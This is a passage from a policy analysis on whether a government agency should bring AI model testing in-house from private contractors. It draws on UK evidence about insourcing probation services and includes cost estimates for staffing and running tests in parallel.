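Most of the other evidence is much weaker. Sasse and colleagues found no rigorous comparison of a service's cost and quality before and after it returned to government. They recommend that government consider taking a service back when the market is uncompetitive, the service needs frequent changes, government lacks the skills to manage a contract, or combining two services would help. The point about skills probably does not apply to AI testing, because an agency that cannot tell whether a private tester did good work is unlikely to be able to do the work itself.

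They also advise starting to plan at least two years ahead, hiring experienced managers, and running a pilot if the service is large or complex. In 2020 they urged the Ministry of Justice to pilot its plan for probation (the supervision of offenders in the community) in one or two areas first. The government took the whole service back in June 2021.

According to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025), the service met 26% of its targets in 2024–25, down from 50% in the first months after the change. It had only 79% of the qualified probation officers it wanted, and managers found that they had underestimated by about a third how many staff they needed to supervise offenders. This shows that a government can badly misjudge how many people a job needs, but not that private firms would have done better, because the pandemic and overcrowded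 prisons added to the pressure and the earlier outsourcing had also been poor value.

A similar mistake would raise the total cost in the 40-test example from £5.2 million to £5.62 million. If the agency doubled its team but the new staff could run only 13 of their 20 tests, it would have to buy the other seven.

Two years of planning would span about six generations of frontier models at Lord Tarassenko's rate. The British guidance suggests a better approach for a body that is not ready, which is to sign a shorter contract and build up its own staff while the contract runs. An agency that wanted to take over the 12 repeatable tests could have its team run three of them alongside the private tester in the first year. This would cost an extra £90,000 if the team had time, and the agency could compare the two sets of results before deciding whether to renew the contract.
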